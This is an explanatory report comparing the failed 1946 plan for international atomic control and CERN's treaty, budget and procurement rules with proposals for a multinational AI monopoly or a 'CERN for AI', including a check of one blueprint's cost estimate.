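The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do any other nuclear work under licence, including medical research and running small research reactors and some power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority.

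International control of atomic energy was feasible because it could focus on uranium, the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction (thorium was useful only in combination with it). Rich uranium ores were rare, and hardly anybody had a commercial use for the metal.

Ownership would also have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal whatever the ore was for, so inspectors would only have to find it.

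The Authority's own research would attract capable staff and keep them ahead of anyone trying to evade the rules. Its engineers would notice anything odd when they visited licensed reactors to give technical help. The consultants suggested that the Authority might present its suspicions to an international court and ask for access to places it had no right to enter.

The weakest part of the design was the line between safe and dangerous work. Licensed reactors were to run on "denatured" fuel, with additives that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a determined country could remove the additives, but estimated that it would need two or three years to turn one power reactor's fuel into a few weapons. The public had doubts, and according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves convened a group of the project's scientists to review the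 idea. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) states that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from such "safe" reactors, so this was a large mistake, although they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing the line as knowledge improved.

The Authority would have had no army able to stop a host country from seizing its plants. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could do the same with theirs. This would have reassured countries that feared the United States, but if the arrangement collapsed, several countries would be able to make bombs instead of one.

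The consultants were much vaguer about politics. Some UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority roughly as Congress oversees federal agencies. A charter would divide costs and benefits fairly, but the consultants left the formula for others to work out.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He kept the international authority but changed much else.

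The consultants had relied on openness and early warning. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could protect itself. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry and insisted that the process begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans would learn a great deal early on while giving up little, and could then stop.

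Baruch may have wanted to reduce the risk to the United States or to protect business. He also didn't want to look like a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. At least one historian considers his plan a propaganda ploy.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Two UN committees would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance. Historians believe the Soviet government didn't expect the Americans to accept.

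Baruch spent much of his effort arguing against the UN veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think this probably had no strategic value. If the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would be war, which a veto would not prevent.

In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No control scheme could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention effectively ended the plan. Neither side paused its weapons programme during the talks.

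### Who would have had to go first

Barnard and colleagues had left most of the timetable to the diplomats. They thought the timetable could decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect how well the plan worked once it was running. That was reasonable from an engineering standpoint, but it left the hardest part of the bargain unsettled.

The consultants sketched a sequence in which the Americans would release information in four stages, ending with how to build the bomb, and the Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, then explosives. The United States could keep making bombs at the start, and the consultants did not say when it would have to stop. The table follows this sequence and adds Baruch's survey. Its last column is partly inferred from who would hold what at each step.

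| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | Who could cheat or walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Some secret theory | Nothing yet | The Soviets could take the theory and leave |
| Survey and control of ore | Its own uranium | Its uranium, and secrecy about its territory | The Soviets could hide a mine; the Americans could stop once they had the survey |
| Transfer of plants | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the know-how to run them | The right to build its own | Either could hide material, or seize plants on its soil |
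| Transfer of weapons | Its bombs and their design | The right to build its own | The Americans could hide some bombs |

The first step carried little risk for the Americans. Acheson's committee estimated that the early disclosures might let a capable country build a bomb in four years instead of five.

The Soviet Union faced the larger risk. If it had stopped its own work in 1946 and the United States had abandoned the agreement three years later, the first Soviet bomb might have come in 1952 instead of 1949. The Americans would still have had their bombs, and would also have known where to find Soviet uranium. The sequence Gromyko proposed would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

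Smaller steps might have helped. In November 1945 Bush had proposed exchanging basic science first, then introducing inspection alongside a gradual exchange of practical knowledge, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. But the last step could not have been very small. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, so it could have kept a large part of its arsenal by hiding five, and five bombs are much easier to hide than a plant like Oak Ridge.

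### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were already bad before Baruch spoke. In February and March 1946 a Soviet spy ring came to light, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year the American administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets were doing the same, while trying to learn what they could about the American programme.

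Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND study, emphasise the American monopoly on the bomb. In Hatz's summary, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

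That contrast supports only part of the conclusion. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, countries that had tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no timetable, while countries without them promised not to acquire any. The superpowers were mostly restraining other countries. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons. They are better evidence that equal rivals can restrain themselves, though they did little to shrink existing arsenals.

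It is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted a fairer offer. His bomb programme continued throughout the talks, but so did the American one, so that alone is weak evidence of his intentions. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

Secrecy made the American offer less credible. Seven weeks after Baruch offered to share atomic information with an international authority, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which tightly restricted such sharing. The consultants had also left some of their evidence out of the published report for security reasons, so outsiders could not fully check their reasoning.

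Domestic politics probably affected the plan's terms more than its outcome. Byrnes came to support cooperation only after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets. A less proud negotiator than Baruch might have kept the milder version of the plan, but that version also let the Americans hold on to their bombs until late in the process. With so little trust on either side, the Soviets would probably have refused it too.

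The UN disbanded its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than the proposed authority would have had. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

### MAGIC and other proposed AI monopolies

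Several people want to apply the idea of an international monopoly to AI. Hatz describes work by Emery-Xu and colleagues that explicitly revives the 1946 idea of international control. In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi proposes that an intergovernmental constituent assembly draft a treaty for this kind of control. He describes the Baruch Plan as a democratic world government. This is an exaggeration, since the Authority would have governed only one technology.

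The most detailed example is a 2023 paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, whereas voluntary pooling of research would leave outsiders free to compete. The suggested limit is 10^24 arithmetic operations. Governments would make cloud-computing companies block larger runs and would verify one another's enforcement. They would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

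Inside MAGIC, researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs whose limits they could prove. They would move to more capable systems only after showing that the current ones were safe, and would otherwise stop and wait. The facility would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and cut off from the internet. Staff would have access only to their own part of the work, would undergo background checks and monitoring, and could go to prison for leaks.

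All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Sharing such knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing, so this promise is easier to keep than one to share electricity from reactors. Later, if general systems proved controllable, members would also have to divide the profits. But only a limited group would see the most sensitive research, and Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule for deciding who belongs to that group or when a system is safe. They explicitly leave aside whether governments would ever agree to a ban.

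MAGIC would put its work in one place, whereas the Atomic Development Authority would have spread its plants around. One site is easier to guard, but if the agreement collapsed, the host country could seize everything. The proposal also allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, which would restore some of the balance of the 1946 plan but give spies more places to copy the weights.

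### What control of chips changes

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Vermeer (2024) concludes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that authorities can monitor. Frontier training currently meets the last two conditions. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that published model weights can undermine controls on hardware.

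MAGIC also lacks the best feature of the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which would have made any uranium mine outside the Authority illegal, whatever its purpose. MAGIC would let companies keep their data centres and go on running permitted models, so inspectors would have to work out whether anyone was using a lawful data centre unlawfully. The 1946 consultants thought that kind of task hopeless for inspectors alone. Cloud companies' records would help, but only if the companies and their governments were honest.

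This could be hard because the threshold is within reach of a small part of a modern data centre. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in 2023, would need about a month to perform 10^24 operations at 40% of their peak speed. Better algorithms make the problem worse. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, 125 chips could produce the same ability in a month after three years. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time, which would bring ever more ordinary computing under the ban.

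Copying the 1946 design faithfully would require an international body to own the largest collections of chips. The American government already owned the plants it offered to hand over in 1946, but governments today would first have to buy or seize companies' data centres.

The transition problem also applies to AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few others would impose national bans and later build a treaty on them. China might see the same trap that the Soviets saw, because the leader would be asking everyone to stop while it was ahead and threatening to withhold chips from those who refused. The leader also could not convincingly surrender its models, since a country that hands over model weights can keep a perfect copy, and nobody can prove that it has deleted every one. The Authority could at least have counted the bombs it received, even if it could not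 be sure that it had all of them.

A breakdown of international control over AGI would also give less warning. The consultants on the atomic plan wanted danger signals early enough for other countries to respond, and could count on the years it took to get from a mine to a bomb. But a government that seized a working data centre could start a forbidden training run at once, or run any weights it found there.

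Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of a stable balance. Until then, two narrower schemes that Hatz describes look more promising than a monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, set norms for its use and give other countries a share of the benefits. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to non-members. Both schemes favour the countries already ahead, so the others would need reliable benefits from the start.

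A joint register of large collections of chips would be a sensible first step in any of these schemes. The United States and China could open their records on the same day, whereas Baruch wanted the Soviets to open theirs first. The register would not stop anyone from training a model, and a government could leave some chips off it.

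## CERN: treaty, budget and open science

CERN began a few years after the plan for an international atomic authority failed, and it required much less of its members. Each government had to help pay for machines that few of them could afford alone and accept that anyone could read the results, but none had to surrender weapons or admit inspectors.

The machines were particle accelerators, which drive particles such as protons to very high speeds and smash them into a target or one another so that physicists can study what comes out. The United States was building ever larger ones after the war, and European physicists were leaving to work there. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed, in a message to a conference on European culture in Lausanne, a shared laboratory for work too expensive for any national one. *High Modernity in Geneva*, a study of how CERN governs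 itself, credits the American physicist Isidor Rabi with lobbying for the idea. In June 1950 Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, to support regional laboratories of this kind.

Supporting a European accelerator laboratory suited American policy. A shared reactor would have raised awkward questions about plutonium, patents and the information that Congress had restricted in 1946. An accelerator laboratory raised few of these questions, and West Germany could join it even though the occupying powers still barred the country from most applied nuclear work.

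Twelve states took part in the conference that approved the treaty in 1953, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. Britain had made good progress in particle physics on its own and was unsure what it would gain, but it deposited its ratification that December, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960). The treaty took effect in September 1954.

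Lew Kowarski belonged to Joliot's team in Paris, which published the neutron count in 1939, and later joined CERN's senior staff. His *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* describes CERN's early history as an encounter between two drives. A later study, quoted in *High Modernity in Geneva*, describes politicians looking for practical ways to reorient Europe and physicists looking for a facility.

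Dominique Pestre, a historian who read the memos and minutes of CERN's early years, found that its scientists could be condescending towards the civil servants on the governing Council. Although CERN was an open, civilian laboratory, the scientists used the prospect of a race to raise money, telling the officials that everything was urgent because the Americans might get there first. They also often presented the officials with decisions already made. Hof (2025), in *Fusion divided*, considers the standard histories reliable for CERN's first two decades, but says they keep repeating the founders' commitment to pure research and overlook the laboratory's later applied work.

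### What the convention requires

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work essentially related to it. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Both rules are narrower than they sound. The first bars work for a military, but not work a military might later find useful. In the 1970s some CERN staff studied whether accelerator beams could drive inertial-confinement fusion, a method so close to the physics of hydrogen bombs that governments had declassified only part of it. Hof cites *La quadrature du CERN*, a book critical of CERN that used this episode to argue that the convention leaves room for applied research.

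The duty to publish covers only CERN's own findings. A separate article lets a member withhold any information it thinks would harm its security if released. This made the treaty much easier to sign for a nuclear power like Britain, which could keep what it already knew secret.

The Council decides policy, approves programmes and adopts the budget. Each member state sends up to two delegates, usually an official and a scientist, but has only one vote. CERN now has 25 members, and the convention requires the following majorities when all of them take part:

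| Decision | Majority required | Votes out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | More than half of those voting | 13 |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of those voting | 17 |
| New programmes, the scale of contributions, the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | 17 |
| Admitting a member, amending the convention | Every member | 25 |

The Director-General, who runs the laboratory for a five-year term, attends Council meetings but can't vote. The Council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss the Director-General.

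### Who pays and who votes

Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over the latest three years with statistics. In simplified form:

member's contribution = total contributions × (member's income ÷ combined income of all members)

The Council can cap a member's share or reduce it for a poorer country. For 2026, CERN set total contributions at CHF 1,232,149,900 (about $1.6 billion). Germany's share is 20.44134%, or about CHF 251.9 million. Britain pays 15.1%, France 13.0% and Italy 9.6%.

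Members' shares of CERN's budget change with their economies and with the number of members, so they don't have to renegotiate the whole budget when one country grows faster than another. In 2010, according to CERN, France paid 15.6% and Italy 11.6%. Both shares are now smaller, partly because five more states contribute, while Poland's has risen from 2.7% to 3.3%.

Estonia pays about CHF 2.1 million towards CERN's budget, less than a hundredth of Germany's contribution, but each country has one vote. The 17 members that pay least contribute 22.7% of the budget between them, and on paper their votes are enough to approve a new programme even if the other eight members oppose it.

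In practice the Council looks for consensus, and large members have good protection if it fails. Members pay only for the programmes they join, although each must take part in at least one basic programme. They can also leave the organisation with between one and two years' notice. If a majority ignored Germany, for example, Germany could withdraw, and the remaining members would have to cover its share of the budget.

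The convention also discourages states from waiting for others to pay first. A country that joins late must help pay for equipment that CERN has already bought, and that money reduces the other members' payments. A member that falls too far behind on its contributions loses its vote, unless two-thirds of the members agree that the cause was beyond its control.

Equal votes are easier to accept when no member is overwhelmingly large. *High Modernity in Geneva* notes that if the United States, China or Japan joined, it would upset this balance by dominating the budget. The United States would probably pay about half the budget under the income formula, and Congress is unlikely to accept one vote in 26 in return. The European members might also not want to rely on a single government for that much of their funding.

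### Experiments without a commander

CERN builds and runs the accelerators, but other institutions do much of the research. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), sends protons around a 27-kilometre tunnel in opposite directions and makes them collide inside four detectors the size of buildings. CERN paid for the collider mostly from its central budget, while independent collaborations of universities and research institutes designed, financed and built these detectors.

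*High Modernity in Geneva* describes seven such collaborations around the LHC, the largest with more than a thousand members from dozens of institutes. CERN and each institute sign a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what the institute will contribute and for how long. The memoranda are not legally binding. A committee of independent scientists reviews each experiment's plans and progress, and a resources review board has one representative from every agency that funds the experiment.

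Costs were the hardest matter to settle. CERN's management capped investment in each of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at CHF 475 million. A collaboration that ran short could postpone a purchase, ask the funding agencies to pledge more, or give up some of the detector's functions, which the physicists called "descoping". The agencies often objected to paying running costs, because scientists were used to working at CERN without charge. Eventually, a separate group of scrutineers examined these costs each year before the partners divided them.

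Unlike Groves, CERN's Director-General can't give orders to a physics department in Milan or Chicago, because its staff answer to their own university. Nobody can order an institute to speed up when it falls behind schedule, though its peers and its funding agency will question the delay.

The institutes keep most of their promises because they need one another. No other laboratory can provide these collisions, and the collisions are useless without detectors. The collaborations also share credit by listing all their members alphabetically, so some papers have had more than 500 authors. ATLAS and CMS also compete, collecting separate data on many of the same questions, which lets them check each other's claims. Both teams found the Higgs boson, the last missing particle in the standard theory of matter, in 2012.

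This arrangement limits the damage from a failure, because one late detector need not stop the others. But it depends on the work dividing naturally into parts. Different groups can build an accelerator and its detectors because they are separate machines, whereas the work of training one very large AI model would be harder to divide among independent partners.

### Staff, contracts and fair return

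CERN's own employees may not take instructions from any government, and the convention bars governments from trying to influence them. The Council appoints them on the Director-General's recommendation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, attributed CERN's success in recruiting staff partly to good salaries and pensions. It also noted that junior staff and even graduate students feel free to stop the laboratory's leaders to argue for an idea.

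Most researchers who use CERN are employed by other institutions. Americans form the largest group, with about 2,000 collaborators, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, although the United States isn't a member. Non-member countries can therefore join and help fund an experiment without getting a vote on CERN's budget.

Member states contribute cash to CERN and pay attention to where it is spent. CERN's purchases came to CHF 633 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. CERN measures fair return with a coefficient, which is a country's share of CERN's spending on supplies over four years divided by its share of contributions over the same period. A member that pays 10% of the budget and receives 8% of the spending on supplies has a return coefficient of 0.8. CERN calls anything below 1 "poorly balanced".

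Most members fall short by this measure. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists only seven of the 25 full members as well balanced for supplies in the year from March 2026, including the two host countries, France and Switzerland. Germany and Britain both have returns below 1. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because if firms in the host countries win more than their governments' share, firms elsewhere must win less.

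CERN tries to correct this with an alignment rule. *CERN Tips for bidding* explains that up to two bidders from poorly balanced states can qualify if they are next in line, and the cheaper of them may match the lowest bid. Their original bids must be within 20% of the lowest (CERN, 2023). For example, if Britain is poorly balanced and a British firm's bid of CHF 1.15 million for magnets is next after a French firm's bid of CHF 1 million, the British firm may cut its price to CHF 1 million and take the contract.

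CERN gets the lowest price, but the French firm that prepared the best bid doesn't get the contract. Cristina Lara, CERN's head of procurement, told the members' industrial representatives in *Discussion of proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules* (2023) that the purchasing rules reduced competition and the number of firms that responded. Some spending thresholds had not changed since 1965, so staff put fairly small contracts through a full tender. The Council raised the thresholds in 2024, and in 2025 this let CERN handle 65 purchases in about three months each instead of nine.

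These costs are modest compared with those of a strict rule guaranteeing each country a fixed share of the work. CERN instead lets a firm from a poorly balanced country match the best price. A government that wants guaranteed contracts gets less from this system, but the laboratory keeps more freedom to buy what it needs.

### Russia and the next collider

Soviet physicists worked with CERN even during the Cold War, Russian physicists continued to do so, and Russia later showed interest in full membership. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and let the cooperation agreement end in November 2024. Mark Thomson, the Director-General, told Swissinfo that Russia's scientific, financial and engineering contributions had been significant and that he didn't know whether Russia would return.

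CERN's break with Russia shows that a treaty's ban on military work can do little to keep politics out. It also shows an advantage of open results. Russian physicists lost their part in the experiments and their influence over them, but they can still read every paper CERN publishes. A project that shared its results only with members could punish them much more heavily by expelling them.

Money is the more immediate problem. The LHC will close in 2041, and CERN wants to replace it with the Future Circular Collider, in a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long. The first of the collider's two planned machines would cost about CHF 15 billion. In May 2026 an update of Europe's particle-physics strategy named the collider the preferred next project, which the Council's president called "a monumental decision", according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador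 de partículas do mundo* (2026).

The proposed funding, as Swissinfo described it shortly before that decision, falls well short of the cost. Members' contributions would cover about half. Thomson hopes for €3 billion from the European Union, and private donors have promised €860 million. That leaves roughly CHF 4 billion, which CERN would like to raise from more donors and from countries outside the organisation.

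The main doubts about the collider come from Germany. In 2024 its research ministry said it could not afford its expected share of €4–5 billion (Research Professional News, *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*). Germany now supports the collider in principle but opposes taking money from the EU's long-term budget, to which it is the largest contributor. Under the current scale of contributions, it would also pay about CHF 1.5 billion towards the members' half of the cost. Britain, the second-largest contributor to CERN, wants to cut its own particle-physics programmes by 30%.

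The dispute was still open in late October, when WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN faced difficult negotiations. The Council should make its final decision in 2028, according to Zakon.kz's *"Будущее мировой физики" с 90-километровым туннелем получило миллиардное финансирование*, and the collider would start work in the mid-2040s. China has postponed a decision on its own giant collider until 2030, which removes a competitor but also one of the physicists' best arguments for hurrying.

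Germany has one of 25 votes and can't block the collider by itself. It has influence because the other members would struggle to pay for the collider without it. The convention's equal votes work well for running a laboratory that everyone has already agreed to fund, but they give small members little power to start a very expensive new project.

### The fusion study group

CERN once tried to extend its cooperation to fusion, a technology with obvious practical uses. In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the Sun and in a hydrogen bomb. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it secretly since the early 1950s. In 1958 they released much of their work on holding the hot gas, called plasma, with magnetic fields. Scientists discovered that all three countries had been trying similar methods and that a power station was much further off than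 they had hoped.

CERN was interested in fusion because its first large accelerator, the proton synchrotron, was nearly finished, and its leaders worried that the engineers would leave for other jobs. Cornelis Bakker, the Director-General, and John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the synchrotron, proposed a joint study with Euratom, a new organisation of six European states that promoted nuclear power and had money to spend. The study could recommend anything from coordinating national work to founding a European fusion centre.

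Hof uses the archives to reconstruct what followed. CERN's scientific advisers agreed to the study but had doubts. Werner Heisenberg pointed out that plasma research would need an expensive new machine, and the British physicist Patrick Blackett warned that it went beyond basic research and could cause trouble over patents. Bakker prepared a press release anyway. On 20 June 1958, the seven of CERN's twelve member states that were outside Euratom blocked the plan in the Council.

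A week later the Council accepted a British substitute. The study group would review the state of the field and make suggestions, but it would do no research and its advice would not be binding. Euratom could send only observers. H. L. Verry, a British adviser, privately admitted that others might see this as "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest". He showed little enthusiasm for the group beyond thinking that CERN's staff needed "some other attractive toy" to keep them from leaving.

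Britain led Western Europe in fusion and had more to lose from pooling research than the others. France and Italy were behind and hoped pooling would help them catch up. On 3 July 1958 Britain signed a defence agreement that restored its nuclear cooperation with the United States, and it was reluctant to endanger this by sharing fusion work too freely with Euratom. The British were soon planning their own laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, and chose Adams to run it while he was still leading the European group.

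The group held its first three meetings in Geneva and recommended against a joint laboratory. In 1959 CERN's leaders decided to keep the organisation out of a field with commercial and strategic importance, and its small plasma programme soon ended. The physicists went on meeting at national laboratories until 1964, by which time about 250 people had attended. Adams described the group that year as "more or less a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds".

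The physicists successfully exchanged information, circulating reports and learning enough about one another's plans to avoid some duplication. But the attempt to share research, equipment and control under the Council failed in the same years that the Council brought the proton synchrotron into service.

That makes fusion an unusually good comparison, though an imperfect one. Hof emphasises British opposition most, but there were also scientific reasons for not centralising fusion research. Nobody knew which kind of device would work, so it made sense for several laboratories to try different ones. The United States had not put its own fusion research in a single centre either. Particle physicists, by contrast, agreed that they needed a bigger accelerator. Fusion would also have competed with accelerators for CERN's money and staff. British officials might have lost the argument if fusion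 researchers had all wanted the same machine.

Practical value changed what members wanted from one another. In particle physics, a leading country gave up little by publishing, because its rivals could use the results only for more physics. In fusion, the leader risked handing the others patents, a future industry and some knowledge of weapons. CERN's duty to publish increased this risk, since anything the leader contributed to joint research would reach everyone.

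A country with the most advanced AI today would be in Britain's position, but with a larger lead to protect and products already on sale. Exchanging safety methods or incident reports might work, much as exchanging reports did for the fusion physicists. It would be far harder to persuade that country to build its best systems in a laboratory that must publish everything. A promise to do no military work would not help much when civilian results have military uses.

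Britain eventually agreed to cooperate on fusion. In 1968 the director of Culham still saw "no pressing need for a single central facility", but two years later the British atomic authority concluded that closer cooperation was becoming important because the next experiments would need very large equipment. Britain joined Euratom in 1973, and a shared European fusion machine began operating at Culham in 1983. Fusion still had practical promise, but working alone had become more expensive. The companies with the best AI models can still raise enough money to work alone.

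## Proposals for a CERN for AI

The president of the European Commission, a former OpenAI policy researcher, the leaders of a European research network and a mathematician writing on a colleague's blog have called for "a CERN for AI", but they have quite different institutions in mind. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found overlapping and competing descriptions of the idea and sorted them into five concepts. Four versions cover most of the range.

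### Four institutions under one name

The most modest proposal would give university scientists the kind of AI that companies now sell or keep to themselves. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) asks governments to fund frontier systems for academic research.

Others want a laboratory for AI safety. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, describes one that would study AI companies' most capable models and produce safety tests, auditing tools and other things that profit-seeking firms might neglect. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, argues that an international body is better suited to research on AI risk than a national one. He looks to CERN and the UN panel that assesses climate science for lessons.

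A more expensive idea is for Europe to build advanced models that compete with those of American companies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has the fullest plan. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes something similar for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would pool their computing, staff and data. According to the Paris Peace Forum, which published the blueprint's key findings, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. The blueprint cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus is the closer match, because European governments backed it to compete with an American aircraft maker.

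The most ambitious version of a CERN for AI would eventually merge the leading efforts of companies and countries into one civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, sketches how this might happen.

| Version | Members | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for scientists (Koukoulopoulos) | Perhaps the EU and Canada | Public, no total | Free basic use for researchers, who would apply for more |
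| Safety laboratory (Chatham House) | Many countries, including some with little compute | Government contributions, no total | Researchers study companies' models and share their findings |
| European competitor (CFG) | EU and associated states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, partly private | Open, licensed or remote, depending on the danger |
| Single civilian project (Brundage) | A few companies and countries, later all countries | Pledged shares of compute, no total | Weaker models widely available, the best ones under guard |

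These institutions would affect existing AI companies very differently. The companies could ignore a public service for scientists, but a safety laboratory would need their help to study models it didn't own. CFG's institution would compete with the companies for chips and staff, and Brundage's would take over their most advanced work.

### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

CFG set out its plan in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) added a plan for governance. CFG wants an institution that makes general-purpose AI trustworthy, which it regards as an unsolved scientific problem. The institution would try several approaches at once, including tools for understanding what happens inside a model and designs with mathematically proven limits.

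The research structure comes from ARPA, the agency now called DARPA. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to independent experts, then get five to seven years to carry it out, with wide freedom over spending. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept nine failures in ten if the successes were valuable enough. They would reserve at least a quarter of the resources for basic research, so that quick applications could not take them all.

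Member governments would control the institution through a board on which each had one political representative. The weight of a country's vote would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director, admit members and approve important decisions about scaling and releasing models, but stay out of daily work. Two panels of independent experts would advise it.

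Weighted voting would give a large contributor like Germany more say than it has at CERN. But some strategic decisions, such as changes in how the institution operates, could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate one of the founders. A few founders might then block a change that everyone else thought urgent. Petropoulos and colleagues partly anticipate this by proposing triggers set in advance. For example, if a model passed a danger threshold, the institution would adopt safeguards its members had already agreed on.

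Security would have two tiers. Most research would be open and lightly protected, while dangerous models would be protected at levels 3 and 4 of RAND's five-level scale. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's best hacking organisations, but only level 5 could plausibly stop their top-priority ones. Some government would surely make stealing a frontier model a top priority. Juijn and colleagues accept that the upper tier might later need level 5. If the institution reached the frontier, it would need level 5 by then.

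Access rules would tighten as models became more capable. The institution would publish the weights of safe models and license riskier ones to approved companies, which would fund research in return. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell only access to them. The licensing stage seems weakest, because every licence creates another copy of the weights, and a thief would need to breach only the company with the poorest security.

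### Checking the €31.5 billion

Juijn and colleagues give enough detail to check their estimate:

| Item | Assumption | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at about €65,000 each | 13 |
| Connections between chips | 28% and 15% on top of the chip price | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
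| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 1.5 |
| Other operations | Maintenance and governance | 1 |

Their total roughly matches their stated inputs. Those inputs give about €0.9 billion for energy instead of €1.5 billion, and about €5.6 billion for the connections instead of €5 billion, but the two differences roughly cancel.

More seriously, this might not buy the infrastructure Juijn and colleagues promised, which was meant to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026. By their own account, Google had already ordered at least 400,000 of the same superchips in 2024, as well as millions of chips it designed itself. The institution would also divide its computing among three to ten research programmes. If ten programmes shared it equally, each would have 20,000 superchips, half of what Juijn and colleagues thought a single campus needed to match the models then in development.

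When Juijn and colleagues wrote, Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft averaged about $52 billion each. At that rate, the four companies together spend the institution's full €35 billion (roughly $40 billion) in about three weeks. If the institution's capital costs grew in proportion to this quarterly spending and its running costs stayed the same, the total would be more than €70 billion. This is only a rough estimate, but it falls within the €25–110 billion range of other proposals that Juijn and colleagues cite.

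The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CFG, because much of the companies' computing serves customers, and a laboratory with no mass-market product wouldn't need that capacity. Juijn and colleagues say Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies at their own approach, but should look for a better one among ideas that those companies neglect. Petropoulos and colleagues add that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources.

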